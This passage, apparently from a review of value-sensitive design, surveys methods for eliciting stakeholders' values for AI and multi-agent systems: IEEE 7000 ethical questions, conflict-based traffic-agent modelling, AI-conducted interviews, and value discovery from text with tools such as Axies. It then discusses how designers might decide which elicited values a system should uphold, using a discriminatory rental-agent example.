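- **Utilitarianism**, which judges actions by their consequences: what values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
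- **Virtue ethics**, which is concerned with good character: how would widespread use change the character of the people it affects over the long term?
- **Duty ethics**, which is concerned with principles that people should follow whatever the consequences: which of their own principles do participants see the system affecting, and consider important enough to preserve in society?

If the local culture has another ethical or spiritual tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

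Next, the team groups the answers under core values. For a voice assistant, objections to the sale of recordings and to unauthorised listening would both go under privacy. Because stakeholders rarely think of every aspect of a value, the team fills in the gaps from law and philosophy. Company leaders and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups of values, using criteria that include the good of society, respect for people and protection of the environment. Finally, the team writes specific requirements for each value, records them in a value register and derives the system's technical features from them. Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the software. For example, a shop whose app lets customers call for help also needs enough staff to answer.

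The standard's supporters advise against starting from a ready-made list of values, because it can influence what people find. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who analysed a system for tracking the location of older customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and identified privacy as the main ethical issue. A second group, which had not seen the list, visited the shop and talked to customers. This group concluded that helpfulness was the most important value, since the customers would share their location in return for quick service.

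The groups differed in two ways, so either the list or the visit could explain the result. Participants in the COPD pilot also had a list of healthcare values in front of them. They reported that it sometimes helped them put their thoughts into words, but it may have steered them towards some values over others.

The best available numbers on the three ethical questions come from Bednar and Spiekermann's *The Power of Ethics* (2023). They asked 71 master's students to plan one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine service. The students first made a product roadmap, a conventional plan based on technology trends, competitors and customer needs, and then answered the three ethical questions about the same product. Most of the telemedicine students worked in pairs, so there were 54 sets of answers.

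| Average per set of answers | Product roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas related to values | 5.4 | 17.8 new ones |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 more |

The kinds of values also changed. Technical values, such as ease of use and security, made up 62% of value ideas in the roadmaps but 5% in the ethical analyses. Values concerning individuals, such as control and free time, rose from 19% to 51%. Environmental values were absent from the roadmaps and made up 1% of the ideas from the ethical questions, so these prompts may not be enough for a system that affects the natural environment.

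The comparison favours the ethical questions in several ways. Every student made the roadmap first and then had six hours of teaching on ethical theories, so they had more time and training for the second task. The utilitarian question also asked for harms as well as benefits, which makes the difference between zero and ten less surprising. Bednar and Spiekermann discounted ideas that a student had already mentioned, but the students still had the benefit of having thought about the product before.

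The order of the questions also makes it hard to compare the three theories. The utilitarian question produced an average of 9.3 value ideas, the virtue ethics question 5.9 and the duty ethics question 2.5. Students always answered the questions in that order, and an idea counted only the first time it appeared. The duty ethics question may have prompted many of the same ideas, which would not have counted again. The results support asking several questions, but they do not show that utilitarianism is the most productive theory.

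A more basic limitation is that the students imagined what couriers, children and patients would value. Spiekermann and Winkler report that each stakeholder in three case studies identified an average of 16 to 19 values, but this figure seems to come from the same student exercises. The City of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would use the approach in its administration, which shows some demand for it but does not show how good the results are.

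Finding more values doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In a dissertation on this research, Bednar reports that participants remained optimistic about the products they had analysed and largely ignored critical arguments they had written down themselves.

### Starting from conflicts between agents

Scenario writers usually have to guess which situations will provoke a useful discussion. When several agents interact, designers can instead use a model to look for situations in which the agents' goals conflict. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for self-driving vehicles and other automated traffic agents.

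Their model describes each agent by its goals in order of priority, the actions it can take and its beliefs, which may be wrong. A conflict arises when, given its beliefs, an agent has no strategy that clearly satisfies its goals better than the alternatives. For example, when two cars approach a narrow stretch of road, each has the goals of going first and avoiding a crash, so they have to agree on which one gives way.

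Elicitation then proceeds in five steps. Developers start with cautious, provisional assumptions about what each party values. They build a simplified model of how the parties typically interact. Using simulation or a systematic search of possible situations, they look for conflicts. They show these conflicts to stakeholders, for example as animations, then revise the assumptions and the model based on the responses and repeat the search until the model reflects what stakeholders expect.

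Rakow and colleagues illustrate this with cyclists who feel intimidated when automated cars pass too closely. Developers first model a car that gives little weight to cyclists' comfort. The search then finds situations in which the car obeys the law and classifies its distance as safe, but still makes the cyclist uncomfortable. Developers show cyclists these situations in different light and on different road surfaces. The cyclists might explain that, besides the distance, splashing water, noise or a blocked path bothers them.

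Developers can also use the structure of the model to identify possible repairs. In this example, the car does not detect the conflict because it cannot detect discomfort. Developers could change its beliefs by giving it better ways of recognising discomfort, its actions by stopping it from overtaking cyclists closely, or its goals by making a short journey time less important. Any one of these changes might be enough.

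The method suits multi-agent systems because it examines what happens between the parties as well as what each of them wants. But it misses conflicts involving anyone left out of the model. If developers include cars and cyclists but not the residents of a quiet street, the search will not reveal that a new route keeps those residents awake. Rakow and colleagues report no trial with stakeholders, so we don't yet know whether the method finds values that ordinary interviews would miss, or whether people find the generated situations realistic.

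The proposed process continues after launch, since no design process will anticipate everything. The system records what its agents do and the conditions around them, and stakeholders can report behaviour they object to, either at the time or later. Developers compare the reports with the records to find the value at stake. If the car recorded only its speed and its distance from the cyclist, they may be unable to explain a complaint about close passing. They could then also record road conditions and splashing, and refine the model until it accounts for the problem.

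This kind of monitoring depends on people noticing and reporting problems. A cyclist who stops using a road will not appear in the reports, and neither will someone who never learns that an automated agent affected them. More detailed records can also reduce the privacy of everyone on the street. Developers still need to decide what counts as a mismatch, because an agent that balances several values will sometimes sacrifice one of them. Rakow and colleagues leave open how often it may do so before it is misaligned.

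### Interviews led by language models

Interviews take so much time that most projects hold few of them. Language models could reduce that time, and several recent studies have had a model ask the questions. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports on two studies that used an AI interviewer. Participants opened a link on their own device, chose a language and completed a short spoken interview without a researcher present. They generally rated the experience positively.

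*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) tested the use of language models to conduct semi-structured interviews on public opinion at the scale of a survey. The interviews produced considerations and reasoning that a comprehensive standard questionnaire had missed. Respondents judged the interviews broadly comparable to a conventional survey and more engaging in several respects. They also rated the interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for friendliness, clarity, impartiality and motivation, although they knew it was an AI.

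These results are encouraging for value elicitation, which depends on people's reasons as well as their answers. But spoken and typed interviews produced different styles of response and qualitatively different data. If a travel company interviewed hosts by text and residents by voice, part of any apparent difference in their values could come from the interview format.

It is less clear how well a model can pursue an unexpected answer. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommended them particularly for studies where follow-up questions are not crucial and emotion is not central. Interviews about values often meet neither condition, since the interviewer has to keep asking why. But the review also described an advantage for sensitive subjects, on which people may give a human interviewer the answer that seems most respectable. Models have improved since the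 review was published in September 2025, so its advice on follow-up questions may already be too cautious.

A model can also infer values without asking about them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for about a month. They instructed the bot to talk like a curious friend and did not mention values in its instructions. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics from dinner plans to anxiety over their studies. A language model then produced a map of what seemed to matter to each person and filled in Schwartz's questionnaire on their behalf.

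Participants largely agreed that the map represented their values accurately, with an average rating of 3.95 out of 5, and 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. However, people may accept a flattering or well-argued portrait even if it is wrong, and Yun and colleagues caution that they measured perceived accuracy. The model's questionnaire answers moderately matched the participants' own, but it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

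The gaps may come partly from what people happened to talk about. Only 6% of the topics the model extracted concerned culture, so the model may have had little evidence about tradition. One participant pointed out that if someone keeps talking about their job, the bot will base its impression of them on that. An interviewer with a list of subjects to cover could correct this, but the study's bot had no such list.

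None of these four projects asked stakeholders which values a particular system should uphold. A designer could do this by having a model present the same scenarios to hundreds of residents and ask each of them for reasons. Interviewing them openly would also avoid inferring values from casual conversation, in which people may reveal more than they intend. Yun and colleagues' participants rated their concern about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values at 4.1 out of 5.

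## Finding values in what large groups of people write

A workshop reaches only a few people, so a government that wants to know what matters to tens of thousands of citizens needs another method. Liscio and colleagues argue that ready-made lists, such as Schwartz's ten basic values, are too general for practical use, and that experts drew them up without the active participation of stakeholders. Many people already write about what matters to them in surveys, forums and social media posts, and several research teams have looked for values in that text.

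### Fixed lists and discovered values

Researchers can classify texts by deciding which values from a fixed list each one expresses, or discover values by reading the texts first and building a list from them. Suppose a resident writes that wind turbines would ruin the view from the village. A classifier that uses Schwartz's list has to assign a label such as tradition or universalism, which includes concern for nature. Discovery might produce "landscape preservation", which is more useful to someone planning where to put turbines.

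Classification has a longer history than discovery. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) describes how researchers first counted words that dictionaries associate with each value, then trained models on texts that people had labelled, and more recently prompted language models without training them on labelled texts. A fixed list of values makes projects easier to compare, but classification can't find a value that isn't on the list. Discovery can, although the names and boundaries of the values then depend on whoever does the grouping. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) cites a warning that data-driven methods can also reproduce cultural and social biases in a model's training data.

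### How Axies works

Axies is a method for discovering values. Software chooses what people read, and the people name the values. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues designed it to find context-specific values, which are defined for one setting and taken to apply there (*What values should an agent align with?*, 2022).

They tested it on two Dutch public consultations from spring 2020, one about relaxing Covid-19 restrictions and the other about energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants saw the policy options and their effects, chose a combination within the government's constraints, and could explain their choices in writing. One person who wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again wrote that loneliness and isolation killed more people than the virus. The researchers machine-translated the explanations into English because some annotators weren't fluent in Dutch.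 The resulting dataset had 59,461 opinions about Covid-19 and 3,221 about energy.

Nobody could read all of these opinions, so the software selects a varied sample. It converts each opinion into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It also makes a vector for each value that an annotator records, by adding the vectors of the value's name and keywords and scaling the sum to length one.

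In the exploration phase, each annotator works alone. The software shows them the opinion farthest from those the group has already seen and from the values this annotator has recorded. An annotator who has just recorded "mental health" might therefore see an opinion about bankruptcies next. They consider which value the opinion reflects, even if the writer doesn't name it, and add a value, revise one or move on. They stop when new opinions no longer change their list.

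In the consolidation phase, the annotators combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first. They explain to each other why they recorded each one, then merge the two, reword them or leave them as they are, and move on to another pair. Finally, they give each value a defining goal. The goal for "economic prosperity" was being able to afford what you need.

Six annotators, in two groups of three, did this for both consultations. Exploration took a little over an hour on average and consolidation about two hours. The four final lists had 9 to 14 values each. "Mental health", "nuclear family" and "belonging to a group" appeared only for Covid-19, while "landscape preservation", "energy independence" and "technical reliability" appeared only for energy. Fairness appeared for both.

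### How useful the lists were

Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' priorities about each value. They weren't told which list each value came from, although they could have guessed in cases such as "energy independence". The values listed for each setting scored significantly higher for that setting than Schwartz's values or those from the other setting, and the differences were large. There were exceptions, such as "control", which came from a Covid-19 list but averaged below 3 out of 5 for Covid-19 and above 3 for energy.

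The researchers also used results from 72 crowd workers who passed attention checks. About 81% of the Axies values averaged at least 4 out of 5 for clarity, but the workers found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's. One confusing value was "distrust", whose defining goal was that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems.

The workers then labelled 100 opinions from each consultation. They applied the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about them. So the Axies values were sometimes harder to understand in the abstract but easier to recognise in what people wrote. However, agreement was low for every list and poor for most of Schwartz's values.

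Liscio and colleagues also checked whether different annotators would find the same values. For each setting, every value in one group's list overlapped with at least one in the other group's list. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two values counted as overlapping if workers labelled even one opinion with both. Matches such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security" are more convincing. All six annotators were highly educated researchers aged 20 to 35 who lived in the Netherlands and worked on values, so a more varied group might have produced different lists.

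Nobody compared Axies with the same process without its software, so we don't know how much the selection of opinions helped. The selection deliberately favours variety, which should help annotators find unusual values but means they can't tell from the sample how common each value is.

### What the text leaves out

The citizens who wrote the opinions had no say in which values the annotators drew from them. In their 2023 paper on value inference, Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that Axies involves stakeholders "only passively", because a small group of experts identifies the values. They recommend that a representative set of stakeholders participate actively and that the list of values change over time. In the travel example, an analyst might read tenants' complaints about rent and record "affordability", when the tenants most want to stay near their families. Under Axies, the tenants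 could not correct this.

People who don't write have even less influence. Explanations were optional in both consultations, so anyone who only chose policies contributed nothing to the list of values. The Covid-19 opinions came from the general population, and Liscio and colleagues note that the resulting values may not represent healthcare providers' values.

Speakers of minority languages may be missing too. Frisian is an official language in the province that includes Súdwest-Fryslân, but all the opinions in the study were in Dutch. Translation can also lose information. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports results from a competition to detect 19 values in news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalised both missed and false labels, the best system that used the original texts scored 0.39, compared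 with 0.28 for the best that used English translations. These were different systems, so translation may not explain the whole gap.

Some values are missing because writers take them for granted or express them indirectly. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals people draw from stories, suggests that annotators agree most when a text states its values explicitly. Language models may detect some cues that people miss. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), models found moral content in posts where no human annotator had, and an independent expert agreed with the models in most of the cases reviewed. But the researchers chose posts where the models had found much more than people did, so the result doesn't show how often models miss something.

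### Discovering values with language models

A language model can read every text in a large collection, so researchers don't need to take a sample. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts and had a version of Claude list the values that users expressed. It found 2,483 different values. The most common were authenticity (3.8% of conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%). People might want these from a writing or coding assistant, so the list may reflect what they use Claude for more than what they value in their lives in general.

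To protect users' privacy, the researchers told the model to record only values that people stated explicitly. If someone planning a family reunion said they wanted to strengthen family bonds, the model could record "family bonds", but it was not supposed to infer "economic inclusivity" from their choice between an expensive resort and a cheap campground. This rule reduces the risk of reading too much into people's words, but it leaves out unstated values. The model found no human values in 54.9% of the conversations.

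In 98.8% of cases, human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation. However, approving a label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. Approval rates also vary between tasks. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), a model labeled moral dilemmas with Schwartz's values, and reviewers accepted its labels 83.5% of the time. Neither figure measures how many values the models missed.

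Studies of thematic analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text into themes, suggest that models can miss much of what human researchers find. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), two versions of a GPT-4o process missed 44% of the excerpts that human researchers had chosen and three of their themes. The model in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) produced fewer and larger themes than a human analyst. If models also group values this way, a value that matters to a small group could disappear into a broader category. The evidence is mixed, because *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (2024) reports value extraction on par with human annotators.

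### How closely models agree with people

Researchers run a stricter test by having people and models label the same text independently. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 social media posts expressed each of 19 values. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, asked six experts and four language models to identify the three main values in each of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) checked a two-stage detector, built on GPT-4.1 models, against 240 human-labelled examples.

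| Study | Measure | Agreement among people | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Rank correlation | 0.20 | 0.17 for GPT-4o, 0.29 after further training |
| Kostina and colleagues | F1 score out of 100 | 58.2 | 56.6 for the best model |
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Cohen's kappa | 0.75–0.81 | 0.62 |

The measures differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Models came fairly close to the level of agreement among people, but in the first two studies that level was low. The correlation that Epstein and colleagues used also exaggerates small differences when a post expresses few values. Kostina and colleagues found a larger gap when they took the order of the three values into account, with the best model scoring 37.1 and the experts 52.0. They tested fairly small models that they could run on their own hardware, and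 stronger ones may do better.

The annotators in these comparisons also rated social media posts they had not written, and nobody asked the writers what they meant. A model could therefore match the annotators perfectly and still misunderstand the writers, whose values are in question.

### Values that readers add

All four models in the interview study named security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts overlooked, or may have been biased by their training. One of their prompts told the models to stay objective because there are no good or bad values. Adding this instruction to a prompt that described the interviewee did not reliably improve the results. It lowered the average F1 score from 49.0 to 44.7 when models processed whole interviews, and raised it from 45.8 to 46.7 when they processed them in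 parts.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models' first choice of value was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among their top three 89.2% of the time. Many of their mistakes went mainly in one direction. For example, they labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. A model with this tendency might read tenants' demand for affordable housing for everyone as kindness towards their neighbours.

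Overall, the models overstated the share of values related to independence, novelty and pleasure by 4.9 percentage points, and understated the share of security, conformity and tradition by 3.0. Yun and colleagues found a similar bias in their chatbot study. But this bias doesn't fit easily with the excess of security in the Chinese interviews, so it probably depends on the model and the material. The models may be confusing similar concepts, so these errors don't prove that models project their own values onto people. Neither study compared the errors with the values the models favour.

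There is better evidence that people project their own values onto what they read. For eight of the 19 values in the study by Epstein and colleagues, people who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in other people's posts. Small teams like those in Axies could have the same problem, especially if their members resemble each other.

Labelling errors also distort comparisons between groups. Yeste and Rosso give an example in which a value appears in 14% of one group's sentences and 6% of another's. A classifier that finds half of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences would report 11.3% and 7.7%. The difference shrinks from 8 percentage points to 3.6, even though the classifier's error rates are the same for both groups. On real data, expert labels showed that stimulation was more common in manifestos than in news, but a small language model's labels showed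 the opposite.

A designer can correct for this by having people label some documents from each group and adjusting the model's estimates to match. In Yeste and Rosso's tests, about 20 labelled documents per group were enough to improve on simple counts for the clearest differences. But annotators have to apply the same standard to every group. In the competition data, where a separate team labelled each language, annotators found a value in 86% of Hebrew sentences but only 30% of French and English ones. Someone comparing residents with hosts would do better to have the same people label both samples.

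## Deciding which elicited values a system ought to uphold

Even if the interviews went well and the labels are accurate, so that the designers know what each group of stakeholders values, they still have to decide which of those values the system should uphold. This decision is easy to overlook because eliciting the values seems to settle it.

### The missing premise

Imagine a town where every landlord has a software agent that accepts or declines applications from prospective tenants. The designers interview landlords and residents, who say they value a close community. When the interviewers ask what that means, most people explain that they don't want members of a certain ethnic minority to move in. The designers could then reason as follows:

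1. The stakeholders value keeping these outsiders away.
2. A system should uphold whatever its stakeholders value.
3. Therefore, the agents should decline the outsiders' applications.

Designers who move straight from interviews to requirements assume, without saying so, that a system should uphold whatever its stakeholders value. Since the interviews have established what the stakeholders value, anyone who denies that the system should uphold those values must reject this assumption.

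The designers have good reason to interview the applicants too, since they are also stakeholders and would presumably object to the exclusion of outsiders. But the premise would still fail, because the system can't uphold both the exclusion of outsiders and their inclusion. The designers would need some other way to choose, and if they went with the majority, the residents would probably win.

The applicants might not object. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation and want less as a result. Even unanimous agreement could therefore reflect an injustice.

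A weaker, more plausible premise is that a system should uphold what its stakeholders value unless there is a stronger reason not to. This explains why designers should consult people. But designers also need a way to recognise stronger reasons, which interviews alone can't provide.

### The objection to value sensitive design

Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) argue in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* that value sensitive design gives designers no way to decide which elicited values a system ought to uphold. They build on an earlier critique by Manders-Huits, who wrote that the framework cannot distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". In her view, designers who take stakeholders' values as their moral guide risk committing the naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring what is right from what people value.

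Friedman and colleagues claimed that people everywhere hold certain values, and that this can give designers moral direction. Jacobs and Huldtgren reply that even if everyone does hold these values, that doesn't show that everyone should, or which value should take priority when two conflict.

They also take up a complaint by the researchers Borning and Muller that practitioners often leave their own values unstated and so claim more impartiality than they have. A designer who quietly deletes "keeping outsiders away" from the list may be right to do so, but the participants can't see who made the decision or why, and the designer could just as quietly delete a value that deserved to stay.

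According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, the framework's developers, Friedman and Hendry, reply that they adopt no single ethical theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". They instead offer a list of values as a starting point, including welfare, privacy, autonomy and courtesy, and acknowledge that it is incomplete and has roots in particular ethical theories. They have also softened their position on universal values and now give no definitive answer. This approach has the advantage that engineers who disagree about moral philosophy can still use the method together.

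The reply is a good reason not to impose one theory on every project, but it gives the designers of the rental system no grounds for refusing the landlords. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* still describes the difficulty of separating defensible values from user preferences as the framework's main limitation. In *What is Design for Values?*, Delft Design for Values distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability and aims for both. The landlords' rule is socially accepted in the town but not morally acceptable. Designers need a standard for judging moral acceptability.

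### Moral values and practical ones

Many of the values stakeholders name are practical. Participants in Winkler's navigation-app survey rated technical qualities far above justice and dignity, with privacy, environmental protection and freedom from bias in between. Winkler concluded that simply letting stakeholders rate values is not an appropriate way to set priorities. Under the survey's ratings, a rental agent that rejected outsiders quickly and reliably would do well despite being unjust.

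*Value-sensitive design and global digital health* recommends identifying the moral values first. It notes that some writers count even morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. It treats moral values as overriding others, and practical matters such as cost and user satisfaction only as factors in a trade-off.

This distinction is useful, but a value's name doesn't show which kind it is. Efficiency in an ambulance service saves lives, while in a shopping app it mostly saves a few seconds. Designers can ask what a practical value is for and weight it accordingly. Value-based Engineering, the approach behind the IEEE 7000 standard, similarly gives higher priority to values that matter for their own sake than to those that only serve other values.

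People also disagree about whether moral values always come first. Steingrüber and Baum point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) that a system also has to respect law and social convention. Taking discarded food from a supermarket's bin, for example, may be morally permissible but illegal. Some people would follow the law in such a case, while others think moral reasons always take priority.

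Sorting values this way doesn't solve the landlord problem either. Residents who want to keep outsiders away may see this as loyalty to their neighbours, and loyalty is a moral value. The designers still need to judge whether that loyalty justifies keeping outsiders away.

### Stakeholder values and human values

Developers often say that a system follows "human values" when they mean the values of the people they consulted. The two can differ in several ways.

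Neither local nor worldwide popularity is a reliable test of what is right. A local group may hold values that most people reject, as in the rental example, but this doesn't prove the group wrong. Early opponents of slavery were also a minority in many places. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be making similar mistakes.

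An institution may also hold values that none of its members hold. Suppose an insurance company rewards its departments for closing claims quickly, and its software agents learn to prioritize speed too. Speed is then a value of the company, even if every employee cares more about treating customers fairly. Similarly, Liscio and colleagues warn that a single consensus drawn from many people's priorities may not represent any individual. If half a town puts safety far above freedom and the other half does the reverse, a system that weights the two values equally represents nobody's view.

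Finally, a supposedly universal list of values may not fit any actual group. Tzeng and Dignum argue that no single set of values applies to all individuals or cultures, and that Schwartz's model may overemphasise universality, although they consider it a good starting point. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Companies and private industry produced the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented. Interpretations of the principles also varied between documents. For example, people who endorse fairness may disagree about whether it concerns only how a system makes decisions or also who benefits from them.

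Designers should say whose values a system respects. Saying that it respects "human values" tells newcomers little about whether it will respect theirs.

### Committing to an ethical theory

Jacobs and Huldtgren propose that designers choose an ethical theory at the start of a project, state it openly and use it to judge what stakeholders say. Some theories begin with a very general principle, such as maximising overall well-being, but this is often too abstract to settle a particular case. Others compare a new case with cases on which people already agree. Jacobs and Huldtgren object that such comparisons depend on a principle for deciding which similarities matter, which often remains hidden.

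They favour mid-level theories, which consist of a few principles for a particular field. The best-known example comes from medical ethics, where the principles include respect for autonomy. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. Designers first make each principle specific by stating who must do what, and under which conditions. If two of these specific rules conflict, designers weigh them against each other.

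In the rental system, designers might turn a principle of justice into the rule that no agent may decline an applicant because of their ethnicity or any stand-in for it. A principle of autonomy might support a landlord's freedom to choose tenants. The designers could then argue that equal access to housing outweighs this freedom, and the landlords would at least know the grounds for the decision.

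Mid-level theories are attractive mainly because people can agree on the principles while disagreeing about their foundations. A follower of Kant and a utilitarian may both want researchers to respect the autonomy of their subjects. This helps a design team whose members come from different backgrounds. Stating a system's principles openly also helps newcomers, who can compare them with their own before they join.

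*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* develops this idea for one theory, the capability approach, which evaluates lives by what people are actually able to do and be. Under this approach, an applicant's ability to find a home would matter in itself, whether or not the town's residents cared about it.

This solution has drawbacks. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people who use mid-level theories specify and balance the same principles very differently. They also leave the choice of theory to the designers, so two teams with identical interview transcripts could follow their advice and build different systems. Gabriel argues that even designers who had found the true moral theory would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful system would impose their values on people who reasonably disagree.

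Someone also has to apply the theory. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, describes a proposal by Manders-Huits and Zimmer to give each design team a values advocate, who would deliberately build considered values into the product. The advocate could stand up to the landlords, but would have a lot of power over people who never chose someone for that role.

### A floor of human rights

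A less controversial option is to let stakeholders decide most things but prohibit violations of human rights, even if the elicited values support them. Gabriel argues that designers may need to build in constraints against oppressive or harmful practices even when a society widely supports them. He thinks human rights are a promising source of such constraints because people endorse them for different reasons. Some believe human life is sacred, while others see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, or as a proven way to reduce harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

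Political philosophers call this an overlapping consensus, meaning agreement on principles among people with different underlying beliefs. It would let the designers refuse the landlords without first settling which moral theory is true. As a similar safeguard, teams using Value-based Engineering check their chosen values against laws and international human rights agreements.

However, a floor leaves most design decisions open. A right against discrimination rules out rejecting applicants for their ethnicity, but it doesn't help an agent choose between a family that needs a larger flat and a nurse who needs to live near the hospital. According to Gabriel, rights not to suffer harm have wide support but give limited guidance, while rights to goods such as housing or health care would give designers more guidance on what to aim for but have much less support. Human rights also mainly govern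 how states treat individuals, and it is not obvious what they require of a landlord's software.

Basing the floor on consensus has a deeper problem. Global agreement about rights is still a fact about what people value, so it can't by itself show that the rights are justified. The consensus is also weakest where designers need the floor most, in communities that reject the right in question. Defenders can reasonably answer that rights rest on moral arguments and that consensus only makes them acceptable to enforce, but this brings back the need for moral theory.

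### What people would accept on reflection

Gabriel's broader proposal is that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral theory. He describes alignment in this sense as a political problem.

One way to find such principles is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. A resident of the town would choose a rule for the rental agents without knowing whether they would be a landlord, a neighbour or a rejected applicant. Most residents would presumably not risk being shut out of every home because of their ethnicity. The method can therefore rule out the residents' actual preference without relying on the designers' personal values.

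Reflecting with better information may not be enough because, as Gabriel notes, a well-informed and logical person can still want to harm others. The veil of ignorance does more because it prevents people from favouring themselves.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, replies that people can also dispute hypothetical agreement. Suppose someone argues that people behind the veil would choose self-driving cars that minimise total harm and give their own passengers no special protection. Others may doubt that people would choose this, or ask why that hypothetical choice should matter if most people actually want cars that protect passengers. Robinson recommends first looking for actual or hypothetical agreement, then using another method for whatever disagreement remains.

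### Moral views as evidence

Robinson also discusses a way to keep a connection between what people value and what is right. If there are moral truths, people's judgements may be evidence about them, much as witnesses' statements are evidence about an accident. A system could then assign a probability to each moral view and choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(a) = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(a)

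Here pᵢ is the probability that moral view i is correct, and vᵢ(a) is how good or bad action a would be if that view were correct. Suppose the designers are 80% confident that the landlords may exclude outsiders. Exclusion has a small benefit of 1 if they are right, but is a serious injustice with a value of −10 if they are wrong. Its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, compared with 0 for treating applicants equally. The designers would have to be more than about 91% confident for exclusion to have the higher expected value. Widespread support for a practice would therefore not be enough to justify it if the practice might be gravely wrong.

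The obvious weakness is that somebody has to supply the probabilities, and Gabriel points out that people who assign different ones would still need to persuade each other. The evidence may also be poor. Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which in its simplest form shows that a large group is very likely to reach the correct answer by majority vote if each person judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. Neighbours who learned a prejudice from each other meet neither condition, so interviewing more of them would add little.

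### Fair procedure, consent and dissent

A fair decision process might give a system the right to enforce some values even if nobody can prove which values are correct. Steingrüber and Baum examine the case for letting everyone affected decide, and they think its most promising version concerns coercion. When an assistant refuses to buy meat, its developers may be restricting a user's freedom on the basis of values the user rejects. Giving the user a say in those values might make the restriction legitimate.

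For this argument to favour democratic decisions over expert ones, four things have to be true:

- A system's values can be a means of coercing people.
- This coercion would otherwise be unjustified.
- A democratic process can justify it.
- Experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with each. For example, an assistant that refuses a request is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan products, if the user can easily switch to another assistant. Experts could therefore avoid coercion by ensuring that people can always choose among several systems with different values.

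That works for people who choose to join a system, but not for those it affects from outside. A tenant who loses a flat to holiday lets never signed up to the travel recommender, so they can't leave it. Rental applicants can't go elsewhere if every landlord in town uses the same agents. A say in the rules matters more to these people than a choice of systems.

Liscio and colleagues likewise argue that involving stakeholders is key to legitimacy. They think stakeholders should consent to the process that infers their values, and that consent should involve more than permission. They also want stakeholders to have explicit channels for questioning the results. In the rental system, a rejected applicant might use such a channel to challenge both the decision and the value behind it. This would help only if somebody had the authority and the duty to change the rules in response.

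A democratic process rests on its own moral assumptions, for example that everyone should have an equal say. Steingrüber and Baum ask what justifies these assumptions if some participants reject them. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on rules too weak to regulate a system, and that strengthening the rules would bring back the problem of coercion. A majority that says in interviews that it wants to exclude outsiders can also vote to exclude them.

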